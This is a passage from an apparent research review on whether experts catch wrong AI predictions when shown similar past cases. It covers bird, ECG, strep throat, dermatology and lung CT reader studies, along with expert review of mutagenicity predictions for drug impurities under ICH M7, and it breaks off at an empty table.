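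The written descriptions had less effect. Experts kept their right answers 9 points more often when the description was true of the predicted species than when it contained a factual error, but this difference could easily be chance. If it is real, the reason may be that a birder who reads a true statement about the wrong species, such as that it has a grey head, can see that it doesn't fit the photograph. Morrison and colleagues caution against comparing the two kinds of explanation directly, since they convey different information.

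The task also limited experts to a photograph of the bird, whereas birders normally consider the place, habitat and season too. In the field, an expert might keep their own answer because the predicted species doesn't occur there in May, which similar photographs can't confirm or refute.

### Heartbeats and their fifty neighbours

A small study with doctors had more favourable results. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built a display for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The model classifies a single heartbeat as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular beat (supraventricular ectopic, ventricular ectopic or fusion).

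The display uses far more neighbours than any in the experiments described so far.

1. The program takes the 32 numbers from the network's last hidden layer as the feature vector of the beat, and finds the 50 training beats at the smallest Euclidean distance.
2. A bar chart shows how many of the 50 belong to each class, and the commonest class becomes the prediction.
3. A row of 50 dots, coloured by class, shows the neighbours in order of similarity.
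4. The doctor selects any stretch of the row, and the program draws those beats on top of one another. If they are alike, they look like a single line, and if they vary, the plot looks noisy.

The prediction is always the most common label among the neighbours, so a doctor can't detect an error from that label alone. But the doctor can see warning signs, such as that 20 of 50 neighbours belong to another class, that those 20 are the closest, or that heartbeats with the same label hardly resemble each other.

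Eleven physicians and three fourth-year medical students used this neighbour display and a more conventional one, in random order. The conventional display gave the model's prediction, its probability and coloured highlights on the parts of the beat that had most influenced the prediction. Afterwards, the participants used the neighbour display again with an editor that let them stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the beat and watch the neighbours change. Each condition had 12 beats, four of them with wrong predictions. The participants thought aloud.

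The paper reports how often people agreed with the model. Counting everything else as a rejection gives these rates:

| Display | Wrong predictions rejected ($H$) | Right predictions rejected ($F$) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and highlights | 27% | 36% | −0.25 |
| Fifty neighbours | 52% | 30% | 0.57 |
| Fifty neighbours and editor | 50% | 33% | 0.44 |

With the highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. With the neighbours, they rejected almost twice as many wrong predictions and slightly fewer right ones. Greater suspicion alone can't explain this, since it would have made them reject more of both. Of the experiments with experts, this one comes closest to showing that past cases improve error detection.

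The study still has no prediction-only control, and the highlights may have done harm. When using them, seven participants first leaned towards the right class but then persuaded themselves that the model's wrong class was correct. One doubted that a beat was normal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then found reasons to agree. The neighbours may therefore look helpful partly because the highlights were a poor alternative. The same doubt applies to Chen's study of salaries and professions.

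Suresh and colleagues give no significance test, but the spread they report between participants implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 5 to 45 points for the reduction in agreement with wrong predictions. This interval treats the beats as interchangeable, although only four in each condition had wrong predictions, and each condition apparently had its own set. Four errors that happened to be easy to spot could account for a good part of the reduction.

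Rejection also has a generous meaning here. Participants often didn't say that the model was wrong, but asked for more information about the patient or the signal before committing themselves. In a hospital that may be just the right response, provided that someone has time for it. The model was right on 98.3% of the test beats, so 1,000 ordinary beats would contain about 17 errors. At the rates in the table, a doctor using the neighbours would question about 9 of those errors and 295 right predictions. (The second number is probably too high, because nearly nine in ten ordinary beats are normal, and the experiment gave each of the four classes an equal share.)

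The recordings of what participants said are more useful than the averages because they show how a past case can expose a mistake. For one beat, most of the neighbours were normal, and the model classified it as normal. A participant compared the normal neighbours with the supraventricular ones and saw that only the normal ones had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike. The beat in question also lacked a P-wave, so the participant rejected the prediction and chose the right class.

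This participant used the neighbours to find a structural feature and checked the query for it. They could make this comparison because the screen showed beats from both classes, not just the predicted one.

Sometimes the neighbours did not help. The specialists who labelled the training data had also seen the beats before and after each one, so some neighbours looked identical but had different labels. One participant thought that several beats labelled ventricular ectopic were normal, and did not know how to interpret the display. Others could not understand why the program matched certain beats. It probably had too few good matches to fill 50 places, because supraventricular beats make up only 2.7% of the training data. None of the participants thought of this until the researchers explained it.

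The editor did not improve error detection. Participants liked to test their ideas with it, for instance by stretching a narrow beat to see whether the prediction would change. When the result matched their expectation, they became more confident in the model, even though a model can respond sensibly to stretching and still be wrong about the original beat. Everyone used the editor last, so practice or fatigue may also have affected how well they detected errors with it.

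### When the advice is always right

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment with the largest group of clinicians, but its design can't measure error detection. The participants were 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. The clinicians judged from a description and a photograph of the throat whether a patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection that calls for antibiotics.

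For the first four patients, the clinicians had the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms. For the next four, they saw a positive or negative verdict attributed to an AI, with one of three additions chosen at random. One group saw the system's overall accuracy figures. Another saw a chart of how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue had contributed to the verdict. The third saw two past cases that resembled the patient and had the same diagnosis as the verdict, and two with the opposite diagnosis.

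The researchers wrote the verdicts and picked the similar cases by eye, so no AI was involved. They made every verdict correct, but the clinicians didn't know this.

| Display | Clinicians | Agreement with the verdict | Patients with strep judged positive | Patients without strep judged negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures | 39 | 69% | 62% | 77% |
| Feature contributions | 39 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
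| Examples | 43 | 76% | 62% | 90% |

Clinicians agreed with the verdict 76% of the time when they saw examples and 63% of the time when they saw feature contributions, a statistically reliable difference. Every verdict was right, so agreement equals accuracy, and clinicians wrongly rejected 24% of verdicts with examples and 37% with feature contributions. The detection rate can't be calculated because there were no errors to detect.

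The result fits two explanations, and nothing in the data favours either. Examples may have helped clinicians see that the verdicts were right, in which case examples might also help them spot wrong ones. Or examples may have made any verdict more persuasive, whether right or wrong. If both groups were equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with a d′ of 1, and differed only in how readily they accepted them, their false-rejection rates would imply that clinicians catch about 75% of wrong verdicts with feature contributions and 62% with examples. Examples would have to raise d′ to about 1.4 for clinicians to catch 75% with them too.

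Examples improved accuracy only for patients without strep. For patients with strep, all three groups were right about equally often. If the examples had made predictions more persuasive in general, they should have affected both kinds of verdict, so something about the negative cases seems to have mattered, perhaps a healthy-looking throat among the examples. But there were only two patients of each kind, and two well-chosen pictures could produce the same pattern.

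The comparison with the accuracy figures matters more to the question of adding examples, because the display of those figures is the study's closest equivalent to a prediction-only control. Agreement was 7 points higher with examples, but the difference was not statistically reliable. As in Chen's study and the electrocardiogram study, the clear advantage of examples is over feature-based explanations. Even that advantage is not consistent, since Morrison and colleagues also mention an experiment by Du and colleagues (2022) in which clinical practitioners' reliance did not differ significantly between the two.

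The improvement in the paper's title is over the Centor score, and it is weak evidence about the effect of explanations. The score gave a likelihood of strep of at most 17%, even for patients who had it, and clinicians judged only 10% of those patients positive. An explicit prediction of "positive" would raise that percentage with or without an explanation.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice would have different consequences, but they left it out to keep the survey short. Their clinicians could also catch mistakes by referring a patient for a throat swab. They referred 40% of the patients without strep when they saw examples and 51% when they saw feature contributions, a difference that could be due to chance. A cheap, independent test may catch more errors than any explanation, as long as the explanation doesn't lead people to skip the test.

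### Teachers who saw errors and kept their scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026) shows how experts behave when they can easily keep their own judgement, although its raters saw no past cases. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw a language model's score and its reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score.

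The researchers replaced some of the model's scores with false ones at least two points away, and 26 of these planted errors met their criteria. The raters knew that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

The raters agreed less with planted errors than with correct scores. A randomly chosen planted error would receive less agreement than a randomly chosen correct score 77% of the time (an AUC of 0.77), where 50% is chance. If clear disagreement counts as detection, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

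The raters seldom changed their own scores, revising 17% of their ratings where the model was right and 21% where the researchers had planted an error. Dong and colleagues conclude that detecting an error does not imply revising a rating. That is true, but keeping one's own score is usually the right response to a planted error, because the rater chose it before seeing the false one. Only about 11 of the 312 ratings on planted errors moved towards the false score. The raters' reluctance to revise also limited how much they gained from the model's correct scores.

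Birders gave up between 43% and 71% of their right answers when the model contradicted them, while the teachers hardly changed their scores. One likely reason is that the birders had to enter a new answer, while a teacher's first score stood unless they changed it. The teachers were also told to verify the model's output rather than copy it, and had to state whether they agreed before revising anything. A bird's species is also less open to argument than a score for pacing. A birder who sees the prediction "Orange-crowned Warbler" may suspect they made a simple mistake, whereas a teacher can reasonably think that a score of 2 is a matter of opinion.

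The planted errors were probably easier to detect than natural ones, because the researchers excluded any that required knowledge from outside the video and any on which the raters had no clear consensus. All 12 teachers missed a real error that required outside knowledge. They accepted a video on cell division that placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, an error the language model detected. One teacher said they didn't know enough biology to judge.

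### What expertise changes

The most obvious effect of expertise is that people know more of the answers themselves. The expert birders could name 46% of the birds and the non-experts 8%, so a wrong prediction often contradicted an expert's right answer but rarely a non-expert's. Experts also kept their right answers more often than non-experts, with both pictures and written descriptions, although the non-expert figures are based on very few cases.

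Expertise also changes what people can get from an example. In the electrocardiogram study, eight participants, all physicians, resolved a doubtful prediction by comparing neighbours from different classes on a clinical feature. The three students tended to say that they didn't know enough to decide what to test with the editor. Three students are too few for a firm comparison, but the difference is what the theory of verification predicts.

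Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from being misled by a well-matched example. Photographs of a species they could presumably recognize led the good birders to abandon most of their right answers. Experts may even respond more strongly to such pictures because they can see how close the resemblance is. Showing examples of only the predicted class therefore looks risky with experts as well as with lay people. The doctors' better results came from a display that showed several classes with their labels.

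This evidence is limited to 42 expert birders and 11 physicians, who saw past cases next to predictions that could be wrong. The 121 clinicians in the strep study saw no wrong predictions. Neither the bird study nor the electrocardiogram study had a group of experts who saw the prediction alone, so neither tested whether showing examples is better than showing none.

A study would not have to be enormous to show whether examples help experts detect errors. Suppose experts catch 50% of wrong predictions without examples and 60% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study needs about 385 judgements of wrong predictions in each group. If each expert judges six wrong predictions, that requires 64 experts per group, or somewhat more than 130 in total once we account for the similarity between judgements by the same person. Gomez and colleagues recruited nearly that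 many clinicians.

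## Reader studies of similar-image retrieval in medicine

Doctors who are unsure about an image often look for similar cases in textbooks or online. Content-based image retrieval automates that search. The doctor submits an image, or draws a box around part of one, and a program finds the most similar images in a database of patients with confirmed diagnoses. The program measures similarity with feature vectors, as the classifiers described earlier do.

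In medicine, a "reader" is someone who interprets images. A reader study usually compares two readings of the same images. The reader first diagnoses them unaided, then diagnoses them again days or months later with the retrieved cases on screen.

Unlike the bird and heartbeat classifiers, many of these programs don't make a prediction, but they do show the diagnosis for each retrieved case. If five of the six retrieved cases are melanomas, the display amounts to advice to diagnose melanoma. That advice can be wrong, and a reader can follow it without looking at the pictures.

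### Six labelled neighbours for every skin lesion

*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) tested nine readers at a Zurich clinic, one specialist with more than 25 years of experience and eight residents (doctors in specialist training). Each diagnosed 100 magnified photographs of skin lesions from seven categories, including melanoma and ordinary moles. A day later they diagnosed the same photographs, rotated by 180 degrees and shown next to the six images retrieved as most similar, with their labels.

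Mean accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, and every doctor improved. Across the 900 readings, they corrected 224 wrong diagnoses and changed 20 right ones to wrong ones.

A reader who ignored the images and chose the most common of the six labels would have done even better. Gassner and colleagues report 89.2% accuracy for this majority vote, but the nine figures in their table average 89.8%, or 92 wrong votes in 900. With the neighbours' help, only two readers, the specialist and one resident, were more accurate than the vote.

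Copying could therefore account for the whole gain. Suppose that readers copy the vote in a random share $s$ of cases and otherwise keep their first answer. Their accuracy is then

$$A(s)=62.2\%+s\,(89.8\%-62.2\%),$$

which reaches 84.9% when $s$ is about 82%.

The 20 lost diagnoses suggest that the readers did not copy the vote at random but were more selective. If their errors had been independent of the vote's, they would have started with the right answer in about 57 of the 92 cases where the vote was wrong, and random copying would have lost them 47 of those answers. They switched from a right answer to the vote's wrong one in 12 cases. The true starting number was presumably below 57, because the same lesions are probably hard for doctors and for the program, but it would have to be about 15 for random copying to explain the 12 switches. More likely, the readers copied the vote mainly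 when they were unsure.

The labels could also have helped by revealing how common each diagnosis was. Almost 80% of the test images were moles, so a reader who answered "mole" every time would have easily beaten the unaided average. After a few dozen screens full of moles, a reader would reasonably become less willing to diagnose melanoma. The readers mistook 144 moles for melanomas unaided and 65 with the neighbours, and this drop of 79 is a large part of the net gain of 204.

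That can't be the full explanation, because the readers also missed fewer melanomas, 14 out of 64 instead of 21. With melanoma as the signal, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 2.1. The readers' diagnoses improved, but this d′ measures how well they recognized melanoma, so it doesn't show whether they got better at recognizing bad advice.

Their confidence ratings offer a little evidence about the latter. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose from 3.35 to 4.03 for right diagnoses but only from 2.72 to 2.90 for wrong ones, so readers with the neighbours had a better sense of which answers might be wrong. Six matching labels probably made them confident and a mixture made them cautious. That is a sensible way to use the display, but it offers no protection when six matching labels are all wrong.

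*Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) also made a before-and-after comparison and found a gain of similar size. Four pathologists graded liver cancers, and their mean accuracy rose from 51% to 81% when they had the five most similar slides available. One early-career reader improved from 48% to 92%, and the mid-career reader improved from 56% to 72%. All four reported greater confidence.

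### Lung scans, with and without a textbook

Interstitial lung diseases are a group of more than 200 disorders, most of them very rare, that often look alike on CT scans. Four reader studies published between 2021 and 2025 tested retrieval on these or closely related diseases and had very different results.

*Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of the four gains. Three medical students and three radiology residents read 50 scans covering 24 diseases, first unaided and then, within two months, with a commercial Siemens program. The students' accuracy rose from 18% to 84%, 28% to 82% and 44% to 90%, and the residents' from 56% to 94%, 56% to 90% and 70% to 96%. The students were much more accurate with the program than the residents were without it.

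The program supplied far more than pictures. When readers drew a region on the scan, it showed them similar cases with their diagnoses. They could filter the list by features such as "chronic" or "infectious" and open a built-in textbook entry on each disease. Readers typed up to three diagnoses per scan, and the answer counted as correct if any of them was right. A student who has never heard of Swyer-James syndrome can't type its name unaided, but may well pick it from a list. Pogarell and colleagues also chose the cases from diseases that the program covers, so the program always included the correct diagnosis.

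In *AI co-pilot*, Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested a prototype of the same program with five residents and 50 scans. Accuracy rose from 18.4% without the program to 33.6% with it, again counting any of three diagnoses. (Their table of individual results implies 17.2% for the unaided reading.) The residents read the scans with the program at least three months after reading them without it. They had only 6 to 26 months of experience with CT and knew only the patient's age and sex, whereas Pogarell's readers also had a short history with symptoms. Both groups had the textbook, so the history, the filters and the choice of cases probably explain much of why scores were so much higher in Pogarell's study.

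Because the unaided reading always came first, practice could have raised the scores in the aided reading, and Haubold and colleagues checked for this. After a year, three residents read the scans again without the program, and their scores were not significantly higher than in their earlier aided reading. When they used the program again the same day, their scores rose significantly. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

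The check doesn't address the unaided residents' lack of books and internet access. Haubold and colleagues concede that they can't say whether the program helps more than some well-written books would.

*Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) removed that imbalance. Four residents and four fully trained radiologists read 108 scans between them. Each reader read 27 scans without retrieval and, about a year later, 27 different ones with it. They could consult any other source they liked in both phases.

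The published result is a rise in overall accuracy from 34.7% to 42.2% (p = 0.083). In the detailed table, however, those two percentages belong only to the readings in which the radiologist looked something up:

| | Retrieval unavailable | Retrieval available |
|---|---|---|
| Looked something up | 33 of 95 (34.7%) | 65 of 154 (42.2%) |
| Looked nothing up | 64 of 121 (52.9%) | 35 of 60 (58.3%) |
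| All readings | 97 of 216 (44.9%) | 100 of 214 (46.7%) |

Accuracy over all readings rose by less than two points. It rose by more both in readings where the radiologists looked things up and in readings where they didn't, because they looked things up more often once retrieval was available. The additional lookups were presumably for scans of middling difficulty. These scans were easier than the ones the radiologists had always looked up, so they raised the average accuracy of the lookup group. The other group's average also rose because only the easiest scans were left in it.

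Reading time improved more clearly, falling from an average of 279 seconds to 222. The estimated reduction was 31% in a statistical model that allows for the extra searching. Some of this could reflect the readers' additional year of experience. Unlike the Siemens program, this one retrieved scans whose labels covered 19 visual patterns, such as honeycombing, rather than diseases. Readers therefore had a list of possible diagnoses but no vote on the diagnosis that they could copy.

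*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) is the smallest of the four studies. Two residents read two sets of 14 scans and could use other sources throughout. In the main comparison, accuracy was 35.7% without the Siemens program and 53.6% with it (p = 0.302), but this compares the first session on one group of patients with the last session on another. On the same patients, accuracy rose from 35.7% (10 of 28 readings) to 46.4% (13 of 28). One resident accounted for all three additional correct readings.

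| Study | Readers | Other sources in the unaided reading | Unaided | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students | apparently none | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | apparently none | 60.7% | 93.3% |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents | none | 18.4% | 33.6% |
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists | any | 44.9% | 46.7% |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | any | 35.7% | 46.4% |

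The gains are 15 to 55 points in studies where unaided readers had nothing to consult, and 2 to 11 points where they could use the resources they would use at work. Böttcher and colleagues also attribute the difference between their result and Haubold's to what unaided readers could consult. Their study's focus on a few common diseases contributes too, because it left less for a search to reveal. Still, studies that give unaided readers nothing to consult measure the value of having any reference at all, and a doctor with an unfamiliar scan is rarely without one.

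### The same network shown in four ways

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) came closest to separating the effect of similar images from the effect of the model's advice. Its 302 raters from 41 countries included 169 board-certified dermatologists. They diagnosed skin lesions in batches of 28, with four lesions from each of seven categories. For each lesion, they gave a diagnosis unaided and then another with one of four kinds of support. Three kinds came from the same neural network, and the fourth showed how often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

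| Support | Effect on accuracy | Mean time per image | Tested with faulty advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability for each diagnosis | 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 s | yes |
| Network's probability of malignancy | no improvement | 5.2 s | no |
| Retrieved images | no improvement | 16.5 s | no |
| Human raters' choices | improvement | 4.5 s | no |

The retrieval display showed the four nearest images from every category, 28 in all, so readers could not simply copy the majority diagnosis. Each batch also contained equal numbers of each diagnosis, so guessing the most common one did not help. Without these two shortcuts, both of which were available to the Zurich readers, retrieval did not improve accuracy.

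The probabilities helped raters without showing any examples, while this display, which showed examples with hardly any advice, did not help. That fits the suspicion that the labels produced much of the gain in Zurich, but the two studies differ in other ways. Tschandl and colleagues designed their interface for phones, where 28 thumbnails are hard to compare, and raters enlarged fewer of them as the test went on. People can't learn from examples they have stopped looking at, and Tschandl and colleagues say that another form of retrieval may still help.

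The result is a reason for caution about designs that show neighbours from several classes. Such neighbours reduced overreliance in the experiment with photographs of birds, cars and dogs, but they covered only the classes that the model rated as probable. Doctors who must compare a lesion with all seven categories may give up.

With probabilities, the raters did about as well as the network, which averaged 77.7% across the seven categories. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) later reported the same pattern with a stronger model. The 41 clinicians improved from 69% to 80% when they saw the model's probabilities, while the model alone scored 81%. These results would occur if doctors mostly adopted the model's answer.

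### What happens when the advice is wrong

Tschandl and colleagues tested faulty advice directly, but only when it was shown as probabilities. For 155 raters, they altered the network's output on some images to give a random wrong diagnosis the highest probability. Raters had a median gain of 9.5 percentage points with the normal output, but a median loss of 6.3 points with the altered output. Raters at every level of experience were vulnerable, including those with more than ten years of practice.

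In the main experiment, Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from how quickly experts answered. Experts who disagreed with the network's first choice changed their diagnosis in 30% of cases when they were confident and 54% when they weren't. Confidence therefore gives experts some protection, but a wrong prediction is most dangerous on lesions they are unsure about.

A network's real errors could also be harder to catch than random wrong diagnoses. A network that mistakes a mole for a melanoma usually does so because the two look alike, whereas a random label may be obviously wrong from the image. Nobody repeated the test with retrieved images, so we don't know whether they would have helped raters reject the false diagnoses or made those diagnoses more convincing.

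The other retrieval studies also contain wrong advice, since no search is perfect, but they don't report how readers responded to it. Gassner and colleagues come closest to reporting this. Their readers switched from a right answer to a wrong vote 12 times, so they accepted at least 12 of the 92 wrong votes. The two readers who were more accurate than the vote must have rejected at least seven wrong votes between them. Based on the published counts, the detection rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 87%.

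Separate results for right and wrong votes would settle the question, and the Zurich data must contain them. To isolate the effect of the images, a study would also need the equivalent of a prediction-only control, in which readers see the six labels without the images.

Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that similar-looking cases could lead a doctor away from a correct diagnosis. Because no resident scored worse with the program, they conclude that this had no major effect. But a resident whose total score rose could still have been led away from the correct diagnosis in many cases.

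In their table, the average resident listed 84.0 wrong diagnoses over the 50 scans when reading unaided and 83.6 when aided by retrieval, while the number of right diagnoses nearly doubled. Retrieval helped the residents think of the right disease, often in an answer field they had previously left blank. The wrong diagnoses may not have been the same ones both times, so these counts don't measure error detection, but they suggest that retrieval is better at adding possibilities than at eliminating them.

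The database that Böttcher and colleagues used contains no healthy lungs, so any search from a healthy scan wrongly returns a disease. Their residents nevertheless recognized every normal scan. This is mildly reassuring, but there were only four healthy patients, and telling a healthy lung from a diseased one is much easier than telling two similar diseases apart.

For diagnosis, labelled neighbours help inexperienced readers who have nothing else to consult, and seem to save time for those who have other references. Neither benefit requires readers to notice when the neighbours' diagnoses are wrong. When the neighbours' vote is right nine times in ten, readers can become much more accurate while accepting most of its mistakes.

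### Use in hospitals

Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) review retrieval in radiology in *Mind the gap* and find little clinical use. In a survey they cite, 48% of European radiologists reported actively using AI, but for detection, classification and reporting rather than retrieval. Their statement that no commercial retrieval system exists for clinical radiology is too strong, since Pogarell's and Böttcher's groups both tested a Siemens program and described it as commercially available. The broader point about limited adoption seems right. Spada and colleagues also report that no retrieval tool is in widespread diagnostic use in pathology.

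The obstacles they list include a shortage of databases with verified diagnoses and the lack of a single definition of similarity. A doctor diagnosing a tumour wants cases with the same shape and tissue, while one monitoring treatment wants tumours that shrank or grew in the same way. Existing programs reduce these kinds of similarity to one distance and don't let the doctor choose which should count.

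Spada and colleagues also list checking an AI's output against similar past cases as one of nine clinical uses. Their example is a study of how retrieval works on liver scans, with no mention of readers. They cite experiments with radiologists for several of the other uses, such as diagnostic support and reducing disagreement between readers.

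## Practice: expert review of toxicity predictions

Toxicologists routinely check computer predictions about drug impurities against past cases, and they have to write down their reasons. Making a drug takes many chemical steps, which can leave traces of starting materials, by-products and breakdown products in the finished pill. An impurity that damages DNA may cause cancer, so regulators care about it even in tiny amounts.

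The rules come from ICH M7, a 2014 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for medicines. *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* (Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues, 2020) describes its limits on impurities. A patient on long-term treatment may receive at most 1.5 micrograms a day of a mutagenic impurity without its own cancer data. At that dose, the theoretical extra risk of cancer is 1 in 100,000. Non-mutagenic impurities have higher limits, so the company needs to know whether an impurity is mutagenic.

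### From a test on bacteria to a prediction

The standard laboratory check is the Ames test. Technicians put bacteria with a genetic defect that stops them from making a nutrient they need on a dish with almost none of it. Only bacteria that mutate in a way that repairs the defect can form colonies, so a chemical that produces many more colonies than usual is a mutagen. A full test uses five strains, each with and without liver enzymes because some chemicals become harmful only after the body processes them.

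Testing every impurity this way would be slow, since a laboratory would often have to make and purify each one first. M7 therefore lets companies predict the result from the molecule's structure, using two programs that work differently.

One program has to be rule-based. Experts write its rules around structural alerts, which are groups of atoms associated with mutations, such as the aromatic nitro group. The 2018 version of Derek Nexus, a widely used rule-based program, had 133 alerts for bacterial mutations, with notes on how each group causes damage and when it doesn't.

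The other program has to be statistical. An algorithm breaks molecules with known Ames results into fragments and learns which fragments are associated with positive or negative results. Sarah Nexus, from the same maker, was trained on 9,882 compounds. It shows each prediction alongside the fragments the prediction is based on and similar training molecules with their laboratory results.

A reviewer therefore has structural features, fragments and whole neighbouring cases to work with. The neighbours can be mutagens or non-mutagens, and the screen labels each one. The heartbeat display also labelled its examples, but the birders saw photographs without labels. A structural alert also comes with a proposed mechanism, which an image patch or a quoted passage usually lacks.

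If neither program finds an alert, the company may treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it. An expert can uphold or overturn any prediction but must justify the conclusion. In the cases below, the reviewers chose between class 3 and class 5. A class 3 impurity has an alerting structure, and the company must test it or keep it under the strict limit. The company can treat a class 5 impurity as an ordinary impurity.

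### A negative prediction without relevant examples

In 2019, the organizers of a workshop of the Japanese Environmental Mutagen Society sent participants 20 compounds, expecting the predictions for them to be ambiguous. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (Foster, Fowkes and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team from Lhasa Limited, which makes the prediction programs Derek and Sarah, reviewed the compounds.

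Compound 11 contains an N-methylol, a small group attached to a nitrogen atom. The Derek program has an alert for this group because it can break down into formaldehyde, which reacts with DNA. Derek rated the evidence "equivocal", which Foster and colleagues treat as a positive prediction that needs review.

Sarah predicted with 58% confidence that the compound was not a mutagen. Sarah's predictions at that confidence are right about 75% of the time. But this one was based on a carboxyl group and an alkoxyl group, and none of the training examples contained the compound's N-methylol group. The examples showed only that other parts of the molecule were probably harmless, which was not in doubt. The reviewers dismissed the negative prediction and assigned the compound to class 3, and the Ames test was positive.

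The examples exposed the error here because they lacked the suspect group, which showed that the group had played no part in the prediction. A reviewer who saw only "negative, 58%" could not have known this. However, the review didn't change the practical outcome. Under the usual cautious rule, an impurity is treated as positive if either program predicts it is, and that rule had already given the right answer.

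One relevant example isn't necessarily enough to clear a molecule either. In the training slides *ICH M7 Expert Review Workshop*, Foster works through another N-methylol for which Sarah does have a similar non-mutagenic compound. He still assigns class 3, partly because the query molecule's own laboratory results conflict. The slides give the alert a positive predictive value of 56%, so 44% of the compounds that trigger it are not mutagens. A reviewer can therefore expect to find a non-mutagenic relative fairly often, even when the query molecule is a mutagen.

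A model can also predict negative because other evidence outweighs the relevant examples. Another molecule in the slides contains a benzyl chloride, a group with an alert in Derek. Sarah predicted negative with 44% confidence because four of the five fragments it identified indicated a negative result. The fifth, the benzyl chloride, indicated a positive one, based on several mutagenic benzyl chlorides. Foster disregards the other four because nothing about them would stop the chloride from reacting with DNA, and assigns class 3.

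### A positive prediction that came from other groups

The reviewers had the opposite problem with compound 4. Derek found no alert but flagged a part of the molecule that also occurs in known mutagens. Those mutagens were all furocoumarins, which damage DNA through a mechanism that needs light. Compound 4 lacks the larger ring system that would absorb the light, so the mechanism doesn't apply.

Sarah predicted that compound 4 was positive, with a confidence of only 7%. The one fragment it identified, a carboxylic acid group, is usually associated with negative results, but the most similar training molecules included several mutagens, and these outweighed the fragment. Each mutagen had an aromatic amine or a nitro group, either of which would explain its activity, and compound 4 has neither. The most similar molecule, furegrelate sodium, shares compound 4's core and had tested negative in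 five strains. The reviewers overturned the prediction and assigned class 5, and the Ames test was negative.

To find this error, the reviewers had to know what made each neighbour mutagenic and check whether the query molecule had the same feature. Counting the neighbours' labels would not have revealed it. The same kind of comparison helped the doctor who noticed the missing P-wave in a heartbeat. It depends heavily on the reviewer's honesty and knowledge, because two molecules nearly always differ somewhere. Discounting a mutagenic neighbour is reasonable when it has an extra group that is itself a recognized cause of mutations, and much less reasonable when the group is just another difference.

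For compound 1, the reviewers used non-mutagenic examples to overturn an alert. Enzymes can convert molecules of this type into an aromatic amine and then into a mutagen. The amine they expected from compound 1 has both a bromine atom and an acid group. The reviewers cited one non-mutagenic amine with bromine and another with an acid group, and concluded that the amine with both was probably harmless too. The test result matched their conclusion, but their argument is weaker than the one for compound 4, because groups that are harmless separately need not be harmless together.

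### The checking procedure

M7 doesn't prescribe a procedure for expert review, so companies and regulators have published their own. The following steps combine the arguments of Foster and colleagues with Lhasa Limited's list of review questions (*Human Review of In Silico Predictions of Toxicity*) and a 2024 poster by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (*Protecting Public Health Using Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships and Expert Knowledge*).

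1. Find the part of the query molecule that each prediction depends on.
2. If a prediction is negative, look for tested non-mutagens that contain the suspect group. Without any, the prediction says little about that group.
3. If a prediction is positive, check whether each mutagenic example contains another known mutagenic group that the query molecule lacks. Set those examples aside and see what the rest support.
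4. Compare the surroundings of any shared group. Something in a non-mutagenic example may suppress the group's effect, or something in the query molecule may strengthen it.
5. Check the laboratory results behind the examples, including the strains, the liver enzymes and the solvent.
6. Search for tested relatives outside the programs' own data, and consider how the molecule could react with DNA.
7. Record the conclusion and the reason. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, test the substance or show that manufacturing removes it.

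The fourth step guards against the easy mistake of assuming that an alert is harmless in one compound because a close relative with the same alert tested negative. In one of the poster's case studies, a drug and its impurity both contain an aromatic amine, and the drug has a reliable negative result. That result provides no reassurance about the impurity, because a neighbouring group in the drug obstructs the enzymes that would turn the amine into a mutagen, and the impurity lacks this protection.

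Companies do make mistakes of this kind. In 14 of the poster's 109 consultations on mutagenicity predictions, the company had dismissed an alert, or tried to, by pointing to a similar compound with a negative test. Common faults were that the two compounds were not similar enough, that the comparison compound had little or no test data, and even that it had tested positive. These consultations probably contain more faults than ordinary submissions do, because FDA staff first sort the companies' predictions and pass on those that look questionable or poorly documented (Kruhlak 2022, *Improving (Q)SAR Review with Structure-Data Files*).

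The fifth step matters because a stored test result can be misleading. Carboxylic acid halides, for example, react with DMSO, a common laboratory solvent, to form a mutagen. The Ames test is then positive because of the solvent, and another solvent may give a negative result, so Foster and colleagues left three such compounds out of their performance figures.

### Seventeen difficult compounds

For the remaining 17 compounds, they compared the predictions and the reviewers' conclusions with the Ames results. The "combined models" column follows the cautious rule that a compound counts as positive if at least one model predicts it is.

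| | Combined models | After expert review |
|---|---|---|
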